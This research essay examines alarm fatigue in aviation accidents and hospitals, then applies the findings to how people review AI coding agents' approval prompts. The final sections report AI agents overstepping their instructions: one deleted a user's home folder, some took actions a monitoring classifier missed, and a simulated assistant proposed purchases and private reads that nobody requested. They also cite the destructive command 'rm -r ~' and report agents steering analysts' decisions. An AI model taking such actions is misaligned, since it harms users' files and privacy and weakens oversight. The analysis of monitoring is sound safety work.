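However, the missing diagnosis explains only part of what happened. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the copilot who was not flying identified the main symptom, saying that they had lost the speeds. Neither pilot began the airline's procedure for unreliable airspeed, which both had practised in a simulator in the previous flying season. A clearer message might have prompted them to use the procedure, but BEA also found that other crews in similar incidents had repeatedly failed to apply it.

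The stall warning sounded briefly twice just after the autopilot disconnected. It started again at 02:10:51 and continued for 54 seconds while the copilot kept pulling the nose up. BEA suggests several reasons for this. Pilots hardly ever heard the warning, and they had trained for it at low altitude, in exercises where they expected it. At cruising altitude it could also sound briefly in turbulence, and crews in earlier incidents had tended to think it was spurious. This resembles learned discounting, except that the pilots had little experience of the warning to learn from.

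The stall warning then became misleading. The aircraft's systems treated the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning. It stopped within seconds of the captain's return at around 02:11:42, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

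A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it cured it, when the reverse was true. BEA says the on-and-off warning may have made the situation much harder for the captain to understand, but that by then it was doubtless too late to recover the aircraft. The misleading silence therefore probably contributed less to the crash than the crew's failure to respond to 54 seconds of correct warning.

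The flight director, a pair of green guidance bars on each pilot's main display, had a similar fault. The bars disappeared when the speed data failed and reappeared automatically when the computers classified the data as usable again. The autopilot, by contrast, stayed off until a pilot switched it on again. BEA thinks the bars' return made them look trustworthy and that they may have influenced the copilot's inputs.

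Authority in the cockpit was also unclear. The copilot flying was the captain's designated relief, but the other had more than twice as many flying hours and informally took the lead. At 02:11:37 the more experienced copilot took over the controls without announcing it, and the other took them back almost immediately, also without announcing it.

The autopilot disconnected because the data were unreliable, so the pilots took over when they had the least reason to trust their instruments. The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection. Any automatic system that escalates to a person when its data fail can create the same difficulty, unless it also indicates which data it has classed as unreliable.

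### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: acting on one bad sensor

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about twelve minutes after take-off. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after take-off. The two accidents killed 346 people. Both flight times come from the US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

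Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s and had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to pitch the nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

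The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains the original design of MCAS. A high reading from either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to make MCAS push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading remained high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

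On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, the pilots brought it back up, and MCAS acted again. The pilots lowered the flaps for almost two minutes, which would have kept MCAS inactive, and then raised them. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots fully countered all but the last few movements.

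The same faulty reading set off several warnings. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The Ethiopian crew, whose left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right, also received a general caution alert. The stall warning indicated that the nose was too high while MCAS was pushing it dangerously low, so a pilot who followed the warning would have lowered the nose further.

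In both cases, the sensors provided enough information to show that something was wrong. On Air France 447, the computers compared the speed measurements and stopped using them. On the Boeing 737 MAX, MCAS acted on one angle-of-attack reading although the aircraft's other sensor gave a very different one.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement from the motion of the trim wheel beside them, the change in flight path or the extra force on the controls. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve that force and, if the movement continued, follow a memorised procedure to cut off electrical power to the stabiliser. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", the second-lowest of four levels of severity.

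Boeing tested its assumptions about how pilots would respond in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have. It did not simulate the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS, so the pilots in the tests had no shaking control column and no airspeed or altitude warnings. In HeraldNet's *Safety board Boeing should reconsider pilots response time*, Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, said of the conditions the Ethiopian crew faced, "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator."

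The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It said that FAA guidance had allowed Boeing's assumptions about those responses and that other manufacturers might have made them too. It asked the FAA to require safety assessments that include every alert a failure could produce, and to develop better methods for checking how pilots respond. It also called for standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots the most urgent action when several alerts occur together. In remarks quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described "a gap" between the certification assumptions and what the crews experienced.

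The strongest support for this criticism comes from a flight the day before the Lion Air crash, when a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same 20-degree error and landed safely. They countered several nose-down movements before the captain noticed the pattern and cut off power to the stabiliser. When he restored the power, the problem came back almost immediately, so he cut the power again. The crew completed three checklists and flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

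The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed across the three flights and that none matched Boeing's assumptions, even on the flight that landed safely. That flight shows that a crew could survive the fault, but not that an average crew could be expected to do so.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual revision that described the effects of a faulty angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to cut off power to the stabiliser and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cut-off switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. By then the aircraft was out of balance, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level.

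The switches disabled both MCAS and the pilots' electric adjustment of the stabiliser. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder logged two brief electric adjustments, which suggests that power was back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. Knowing the procedure was not enough if the pilots started it late or could not finish it by hand.

The NTSB based its account on preliminary accident reports and focused on certification. It did not measure how much faster the crews would have acted with fewer alerts. The alerts may plausibly have slowed them, which would be consistent with earlier research on emergencies, but evidence from the crashes alone is not enough to separate the effect of the alerts from those of training, the physical forces on the controls and the behaviour of MCAS.

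### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators write long reports about events that end in disaster, so the reports are useful for learning how alarms and bad data can contribute to an accident, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Suppose operators miss an important alarm in 200 floods, and an interlock, a colleague or luck prevents harm in 199 of them. Investigators of the remaining flood will correctly report that an operator missed an important alarm. A reader could easily conclude that missing such an alarm usually leads to disaster, although it did so in only one of the 200 floods.

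Reising and Montgomery's console data showed that large alarm floods are fairly common, yet refinery explosions are rare. Most operators in large floods must therefore either cope or have other equipment that keeps their mistakes from doing lasting harm. Accident reports do not show how many operators are in each group.

The BEA partly avoided this problem by examining earlier airspeed failures on similar Airbus aircraft. It found that other crews had also failed to react to the stall warning as expected, but had not lost their aircraft. Ignoring the first brief warnings was therefore fairly common and cannot by itself explain why this flight crashed.

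Hindsight makes the right choice look more obvious than it was. An investigator who knows that the debutaniser's outlet was shut can pick out the relevant alarms at Milford Haven, but the operator had to find them without knowing what to look for. AEP's call at 14:32 concerned a line that had already reconnected, and AEP later doubted some of its own readings. The call looks like a decisive clue now because three lines failed afterwards.

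The records also have gaps, sometimes on the points that matter most. The flight recorder on Air France 447 did not store the airspeed shown on the right-hand display, in front of the copilot who was flying. At FirstEnergy, an operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms. Investigators could not establish whether the operator wrote it at that time or added it later, after learning when the last alarm had arrived. If the operator wrote it at 14:14, someone in the control room knew about the failure almost from the start. Statements about what people believed or felt are usually less certain than the timings around them.

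Counting the causes in published reports cannot show how often alarm floods cause accidents, because investigators work for different purposes. BEA investigations do not aim to assign blame, NERC explicitly assigned responsibility to organisations, and the NTSB wrote to change how the FAA certifies aircraft. One report could therefore treat a missed alarm as a human error, while others treat the same alarm as a design fault or a management failure.

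The accidents also predate AI agents built on language models. The automation followed fixed rules, and MCAS would have repeated the same action for as long as the sensor reading stayed high. The driverless cars that stalled in 2025 are a closer match for many agents asking a few people for help.

The largest gap in the evidence is reports on alarm floods that people handled well. A company has little reason to investigate a disturbance that an operator controlled in twenty minutes, and even less reason to publish the result. A record of what that operator checked, ignored and did first could be compared with what operators did in accidents. The earlier Lion Air crew landed safely, and investigators examined what they did because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight.

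## What has alarm fatigue done in hospitals?

Hospital studies are the largest body of field evidence on alarm fatigue, the slower or weaker response that follows long exposure to alarms that mostly need no action. Bedside monitors log every alarm and a camera can record whether anyone comes, so researchers can also study shifts on which someone missed an alarm and nothing happened. Accident investigators rarely examine such shifts.

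### Volume and accuracy

In March 2013, monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) logged all of them in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two such patients would have about 16 audible alarms an hour, above the industrial maximum of 12 but far below a flood.

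Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms of six types, all warning of an abnormal heart rhythm, and found 88.8 percent of them false. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, were false, compared with 97 percent of those for one kind of slow rhythm. The researchers did not judge the other 2.5 million alarms, so the 88.8 percent applies only to these six types.

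Many true alarms needed no treatment either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, only 12 were for episodes that lasted at least thirty seconds, the guideline threshold for drug treatment. These counts exclude one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself.

Some of the false alarms came from bad data that the monitor could have detected. Toothbrushing can shake the electrodes enough to imitate a lethal rhythm on six of the seven heart traces while the seventh shows a normal beat. The bedside screens displayed only two traces, so a nurse often could not see the normal one. Poor settings caused other needless alarms. One patient with a persistent irregular rhythm had a heart rate of 130 to 135 and an alarm limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the patient averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

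Later counts are also high. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87 percent of which lasted thirty seconds or less. A short alarm can still be true, so duration is weaker evidence of a false alarm than checking each heart trace. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* reports that children's wards average 42 to 155 alarms per monitored patient per day, and that 9 to 25 percent of patients produce most of them.

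Hospital researchers call an alarm "actionable" if it needs attention or treatment. All other alarms, true or false, are nuisance alarms. APSF (2019), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, warns that researchers have used such terms interchangeably, which makes percentages from different studies hard to compare. Paine, Goel and colleagues, in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, found that the actionable share ranged from under 1 to 26 percent in adult intensive care and from 20 to 36 percent on adult wards. It was 1 percent on the one children's ward with a figure. Their summary that 74 to 99 percent of alarms were not actionable fits intensive care but not the adult wards.

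### Do nuisance alarms slow nurses down?

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital. When an alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They compared this time with the number of nuisance alarms that patient had set off in the previous two hours.

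The study's statistical model estimated a response time in intensive care of 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 nuisance alarms, 5.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On an ordinary ward, the estimates were 7.7, 11.5 and 15.6 minutes.

The raw figures show a less clear pattern. On the ward, the median response time was 9.8 minutes in the group with the fewest nuisance alarms and 8.3 minutes in the group with the most. The slowdown was among the slowest responses, as a quarter of the alarms in the highest group went unanswered for more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in the lowest. The highest groups were also small, with 58 alarms on the ward and 27 in intensive care.

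The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for workload or differences between patients. A nurse with a demanding second patient would be slow to answer no matter how many nuisance alarms had sounded. It is also reasonable for a nurse to respond more slowly to a child's sixth alarm after finding a loose sensor the first five times.

A larger study by the same group did adjust for such factors. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that it covered 38 nurses and 100 children, whose monitors raised 11,745 alarms, only 50 of them actionable. The number of nuisance alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time, but several other things did.

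| Circumstance | Response time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min with more than two |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min with a year or more |
| Earlier alarm had needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min if none had |
| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family present |

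The larger study is better evidence for wards because of the adjustment, and it suggests that a bad two hours isn't enough to wear a nurse down. It covered only one inpatient unit, so it doesn't overturn the intensive care result, and long-term exposure could still matter. Newer nurses responded twice as fast, perhaps because they had not yet learned to discount alarms or were worse at telling which ones could wait. Responses also became slightly slower with each hour of a shift, as the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports. This could be because nurses got tired or because they had learned more about their patients.

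For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) filmed the rooms of ten premature infants in a Dutch neonatal unit for 2,369 hours. The monitors and ventilators raised 5,967 alarms of the most serious category, each of which also went to the nurses' handheld devices. Of the alarms raised when no nurse was in the room, only 26 percent brought one within 90 seconds.

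That figure is less worrying than it first seems, because many alarms were over before anyone could have reached the room. Half of the low-oxygen alarms, the most common kind, lasted ten seconds or less, while the nurses who came took a median of 55 seconds. Nurses could also check an infant's traces on a screen elsewhere in the unit, which the study did not count as a response. They were more likely to come for longer alarms, and much less likely to come for a ventilator alarm than for a low-oxygen alarm.

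In the model, 30 percent of the variation came from differences between infants that the other factors did not capture. Nurses responded more often to infants with acute problems such as sepsis and less often to those with chronic lung disease. The model did not include workload or the nurse's experience, and the study covered only ten infants. Still, the pattern suggests that nurses were choosing which alarms to answer and had not simply stopped noticing them.

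### What is known about deaths

In 2010, a patient at a prestigious US medical centre died after a cardiac arrest. Several low-heart-rate alarms had gone off before the arrest, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. The federal Medicare agency, quoted by Drew and colleagues, concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death. That is plausible, but staff could also have missed the alarms because they were out of earshot or busy with someone else.

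The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued an alert on alarm safety in 2013. According to Bonafide and colleagues, the alert named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in alarm-related sentinel events, the Commission's term for unexpected deaths and serious injuries. This finding is based on how reviewers explained the cases that reached them, so it doesn't show how often alarm fatigue kills patients.

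Figures from the US Food and Drug Administration have the same weakness. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, cite 237 deaths linked to neglected alarms between 2002 and 2004, and 73 alarm-related deaths in four months of 2010, 33 of them involving patient monitors. That is about 79 deaths a year in the earlier period and a rate of 219 a year in the later one. Different definitions or better reporting could explain the whole increase. An alarm-related death may also involve a badly set limit or an alarm that someone had switched off, neither of which proves fatigue.

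Direct observation would be better evidence, but it is expensive. The larger Philadelphia study recorded one actionable alarm for every 11 hours of video. If nurses missed one actionable alarm in a thousand, and each miss seriously harmed the patient, researchers would have to film for about 11,000 hours to expect one such case. At the $300 an hour that Joshi and colleagues cite for collecting and analysing video, that would cost more than $3 million.

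Patients have almost certainly died because staff had learned to ignore alarms. The number is unknown, and the available reports can't show whether it is rising or falling.

### Do fewer alarms mean better care?

Hospitals have tried to reduce alarms by widening the limits that trigger them, adding a short delay before they sound, and taking better care of electrodes. Paine and colleagues found eight studies of such changes, and the table shows five of them.

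| Change | Design | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen limit of 85% instead of 90% | Randomised trial, recovery room | 61% fewer | Low oxygen for over a minute in 6%, against 2% |
| Disposable electrode wires | Randomised by group, cardiac unit | 29% fewer signal-loss alarms | No adverse outcomes reported |
| New electrodes every day | Before and after, adult units | 46% fewer | Not reported |
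| Wider limits and new priorities | Before and after, cardiac unit | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
| Wider limits, delays, daily electrodes, earlier end to monitoring | Series over time, children's ward | From 180 to 40 per patient-day | No missed sudden deteriorations |

In the oxygen trial, the lower limit removed most of the alarms, but more patients went short of oxygen for over a minute, so a drop in alarm counts does not show that a change is safe. The researchers later calculated that a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit, but it would also have delayed the detection of sudden severe drops. Better wires and fresh electrodes avoid this trade-off because they remove false signals without changing what counts as dangerous. Small before-and-after studies that report no adverse events are only weak evidence of safety, because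 such events are rare enough for a small study to miss.

One ward in the review did report better outcomes. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell by about half. But the ward started monitoring every patient's oxygen at the same time as it introduced wide alarm limits and alarm delays. The extra monitoring may well have helped more than the low alarm rate.

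Few researchers have checked whether nurses respond better once there are fewer alarms. Yousefinya and colleagues watched an Iranian intensive care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after workshops on managing alarms. False alarms fell by 53.8 percent, and the share of alarms that got an effective response rose from 38.9 to 46.9 percent. But the share rose only because the total number of alarms fell. Effective responses dropped from 270 to 245, even though true alarms nearly doubled. It is hard to call that an improvement. The study also had no comparison unit or data on patient outcomes.

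Results from Harlem Hospital in New York were worse. According to The Hospitalist's *Alarm reductions don't improve ICU response times*, staff in a 20-bed intensive care unit changed the default settings on monitors, pumps and ventilators, and told nurses that the remaining alarms were more urgent. Alarms fell from 4.5 to about 1.3 per patient per hour. Yet the share of responses within 60 seconds fell from 60 percent one month into the programme to 12 percent after four months.

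Afua Kunadu, who presented the results, suggested that staff were still conditioned to expect alarms that need no action, and that changing this might take years. Old habits could explain why responses did not improve, but not why they got so much worse in three months. Perhaps the effect of the training wore off. The report was a conference presentation about one unit and gave no response figure from before the programme, so it is best read as a warning that fewer alarms do not guarantee faster responses.

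### What questionnaires measure

Much of the research on alarm fatigue uses questionnaires. For *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a university hospital in Munich. Their questionnaire has nine statements, such as "Alarms reduce my concentration and attention", and gives a total score from 0 to 36. The average was 17.7, which they describe as moderate to high fatigue.

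Nurses who worked more than eight days a month scored 18.1, and those who worked eight or fewer scored 16.1. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between nurses with more and less than a year's experience. But only nine nurses in the comparison worked eight days or fewer. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 points lower to 6 points higher for those who worked more, which is consistent with either a sizeable effect or none. Days worked are also a crude measure of exposure, since a part-time nurse hears as many alarms per shift as a full-time one.

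A more basic problem is that the questionnaire does not record whether anyone missed an alarm. Nurses can find alarms exhausting and still answer every important one, or ignore them without feeling fatigued. Four of the nine statements concern how the ward manages alarms, such as whether staff regularly adjust the limits. Answers to those four were only loosely related, with a reliability score of 0.53, below the usual minimum of 0.70. The total score did correlate with the nurses' own ratings of their fatigue, but both are self-reports.

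*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that there is no consensus on how to measure alarm fatigue, and no good evidence of how strongly it depends on alarm load. Response time is more objective than a questionnaire, but an average over all alarms counts a slow response to an alarm caused by a loose sensor as a failure. The share of actionable alarms that staff act on would be closest to what matters for patients. Measuring it is slow because someone has to review the recordings for alarms that should have led to action but did not, and even a long study will find few of them.

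### When ignoring an alarm is sound judgement

The larger Philadelphia study provides the best evidence that nurses ignore alarms selectively. Nurses often took many minutes to respond to an alarm, but Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that they responded to actionable alarms in under one minute on average. Its researchers concluded that the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would be important. That conclusion rests on at most 50 alarms, so the study cannot rule out an occasional disastrous delay.

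A nurse could hardly have responded to every alarm in person. The children in that study averaged about 21 alarms an hour, so a nurse with two of them would have had about 43. Spending one minute on each would take up more than two-thirds of the nurse's time, and fewer than one in 200 would need action. The nurse would have less time for medication, feeding and watching other patients.

Nurses can also use information that the monitor does not. Taiwanese nurses interviewed for *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) described widening the alarm limits for stable patients and keeping them tighter for those in danger. They ran to red alarms, which signal a possible threat to life. One said that if an alarm kept ringing after a nurse had adjusted its limits, something might be wrong with the patient.

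Such judgement depends on the patient continuing to behave as before. An infant with chronic lung disease may set off dozens of harmless low-oxygen alarms and then develop an infection, and the next alarm will sound the same as the others. Joshi and colleagues cite research that links low-oxygen episodes lasting more than a minute with later death or disability in very premature infants, so even a short delay can matter.

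Whether ignoring an alarm is sound therefore depends on what the nurse knows at the time. A nurse who has just seen the patient or checked the trace has a reason not to respond, but one who assumes the alarm is false because most alarms are false is relying on the base rate alone and will miss the rare patient whose alarm is real. The two look the same on video, which is a large part of why the dispute over alarm fatigue has lasted so long.

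### From steady load to sudden flood

Nurses hear alarms all day from unrelated patients, and most need no action, unlike the burst of true alarms that follows a pump failure. Hospital studies are therefore more useful for understanding the habits operators bring to an alarm flood than for predicting how well they will perform during one. The studies may apply more directly to a person who spends the day answering an AI agent's approval prompts, if most of those prompts are harmless.

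The patient in San Francisco had 211 alarms an hour for six days, or about 35 every ten minutes, which is more than three times the flood threshold. But nearly all of them were the same two alarms about a condition the staff already knew of, so a nurse could understand the whole list at a glance. An operator in a flood instead has to make sense of alarms from many parts of the plant, in a combination that may be new.

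The effect of staffing is more likely to carry over. Nurses with one patient responded about three times as fast as those with more than two, which fits the laboratory finding by Manzey and colleagues that people check doubtful alarms when they have time. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) notes that simultaneous alarms from several patients force a nurse to choose between them. An alarm flood creates the same competition for attention, but more severely.

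In the video studies, the session closest to an alarm flood was that of a child in intensive care who had 1,430 alarms in five hours, or about 48 every ten minutes. Bonafide and colleagues excluded that session from their analysis as an outlier. The nurse was already at the bedside for 1,378 of the alarms, so there was almost no response time to measure.

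## How well do people review an AI agent's requests for approval?

People who supervise an AI agent spend much of their time answering requests that turn out to be harmless, like nurses hearing alarms that need no action. Ignoring a request is harder than ignoring an alarm because the agent stops until somebody answers, and approving the request is the quickest way to get it working again. Most of the evidence on how carefully people answer comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer.

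### What an approval prompt asks

Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, which are text instructions to run programs or change files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it pauses before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

Suppose an agent asks to run `rm -r build`, which deletes the folder `build` and everything in it. The folder holds generated files that the agent can easily recreate, so most users would be right to allow this. The command `rm -r ~` looks just as ordinary, but in the shell `~` means the user's home folder, so the command would delete almost all of the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wiped a home folder this way while trying to delete a file named `~`.

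To judge a request well, a reviewer needs to know what the command will do on that particular computer and whether the task calls for it, but the approval prompt may show neither.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic reported a trial of how often people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

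The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a second AI model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It let through only six of the commands that testers had refused.

With this many testers, chance has little effect on the human catch rate, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 16 percent. The catch rate among developers at work is much less certain.

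Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the trial to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The article does not list the dangerous commands, so readers cannot judge how obvious they were or whether they were a kind the classifier handles well. The classifier's score is, however, in line with a less flattering test in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where an earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic also wrote there that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

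The test environment is a bigger problem for the human figure. The testers couldn't lose their own files, and some may have assumed, correctly, that approving a command would do no harm. Developers working on their own projects know which folders matter and have to deal with any damage. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and a command swapped in from outside the task ought to have looked out of place. The trial can't show which of these effects was stronger. Even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

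Anthropic also leaves out the testers' false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands they refused. A tester who refused 13.6 percent of all commands at random would have the same catch rate as the group. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3 percent of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones somewhat, but not well.

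The company also examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, however, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Some of the harmful actions under manual approval may never have produced a prompt, because users can set standing rules that let commands run without one. The comparison suggests that manual mode protects people less in practice, but it provides little evidence of how well they review the prompts they see.

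Independent developer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on the article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* in a post of the same name, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe. He also pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11 percent of the commands through. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

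### Did the testers get tired?

Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed about the same.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people at different points in a session, not between the same people when fresh and when tired. Fatigue is an obvious explanation for the difference, but the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start, since people who approve everything immediately get through prompts faster than people who read them. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous command, or how many testers were in each group.

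Learned discounting would also produce a decline, since a tester 50 prompts into a session had seen only harmless commands. Rest should help a tired reviewer but would not change what the reviewer has learned about the prompts. The commands may also change as a task goes on. A request to delete files looks more natural at the end of a job, when there is something to clean up, than at the beginning.

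Whatever its cause, the decline accounts for only a small part of the failure. If every tester had caught dangerous commands at the early rate of 17 percent, the group would have caught about 179 instead of 143, and about 874 of the 910 misses would have remained. Shorter sessions might help a little, but most people missed the command even when they had answered few prompts. They may have formed a habit of approving in earlier work, or may not have understood what they were reading.

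### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from 93 percent in Anthropic's earlier account. Many people may well be clicking through without reading, as Anthropic infers, but a high approval rate can't prove it, because most requests deserve approval.

Suppose 1,000 prompts include 10 dangerous ones. A careful user refuses all 10, and 20 harmless ones they would rather handle differently. A careless user refuses 30 prompts at random and will most likely catch none of the dangerous ones. Both users approve 97 percent of the prompts, so researchers can tell them apart only if they know which prompts were dangerous. This is why the trial is more informative than the usage data, despite its artificial setting.

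Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, a much higher rate than for commands. A plan is probably easier to read than a command and gives more information about what the user will get, so people may well give it more thought. But the two rejection rates measure different things, since users often reject a plan just because they want something else, while they have little reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder.

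Even when people engage with an agent's proposals, they may not judge them independently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time. Because the assignment was random, the merits of the options cannot explain the pattern.

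The settings people choose are better evidence of how they feel about prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of the rules were broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can also delete files.

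A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks bypassed, and 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62 percent includes users who once silenced a single harmless command as well as users who never see a prompt, so it makes the problem sound worse than it is.

Experienced users also rely on automatic approval more often. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share passes 40 percent by about 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Growing trust or impatience could explain the rise, but people who distrusted the agent are also less likely to have stayed for 750 sessions.

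### An experiment in which people did much better

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people who do not work in software. Yan registered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and personal errands. Of the 18 actions it proposed, eleven were part of the user's request, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

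One group approved or refused each action. A second group had an automatic mode, in which a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group began by setting policies, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Overreach prompts approved | Overreach blocked overall |
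|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 18 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 60% |
| Automatic mode | 10 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 54% |
| User-written policies | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 40% |

Participants with manual approval blocked 60 percent of the overreach and allowed 94 percent of the requested actions. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

The policies gave the weakest protection because most of the rules only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and usually agreed when the assistant asked. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and no requested ones, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". The 67 percent approval rate is not strictly comparable with the others, since people who had chosen "never" saw no prompt to approve. This doesn't affect the overall difference in blocking. After statistical adjustment, the policies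 blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than manual approval, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8 to 32 points.

The automatic mode removed eight harmless prompts, leaving ten, of which seven deserved refusal. If people take prompts less seriously when most are harmless, they should have refused more of those seven than under manual approval. They refused slightly fewer, though the difference could easily be chance. Eighteen prompts in one short session may be too few for this habit to develop.

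### Why the two results differ

Yan's participants refused 60 percent of the actions they should have refused, and Anthropic's testers 14 percent. The studies differed in almost every respect.

| | Anthropic's trial | Yan's manual approval group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1,053 professional testers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
| What they should have refused | A clearly dangerous command | Mostly mild overreach |
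| How often it appeared | Once per session | 7 of 18 actions |
| How the prompt described it | As a command | In plain language |
| Other work at the same time | A coding task | None |
| Preparation | Not told what the study measured | Eight questions about what an assistant may do |

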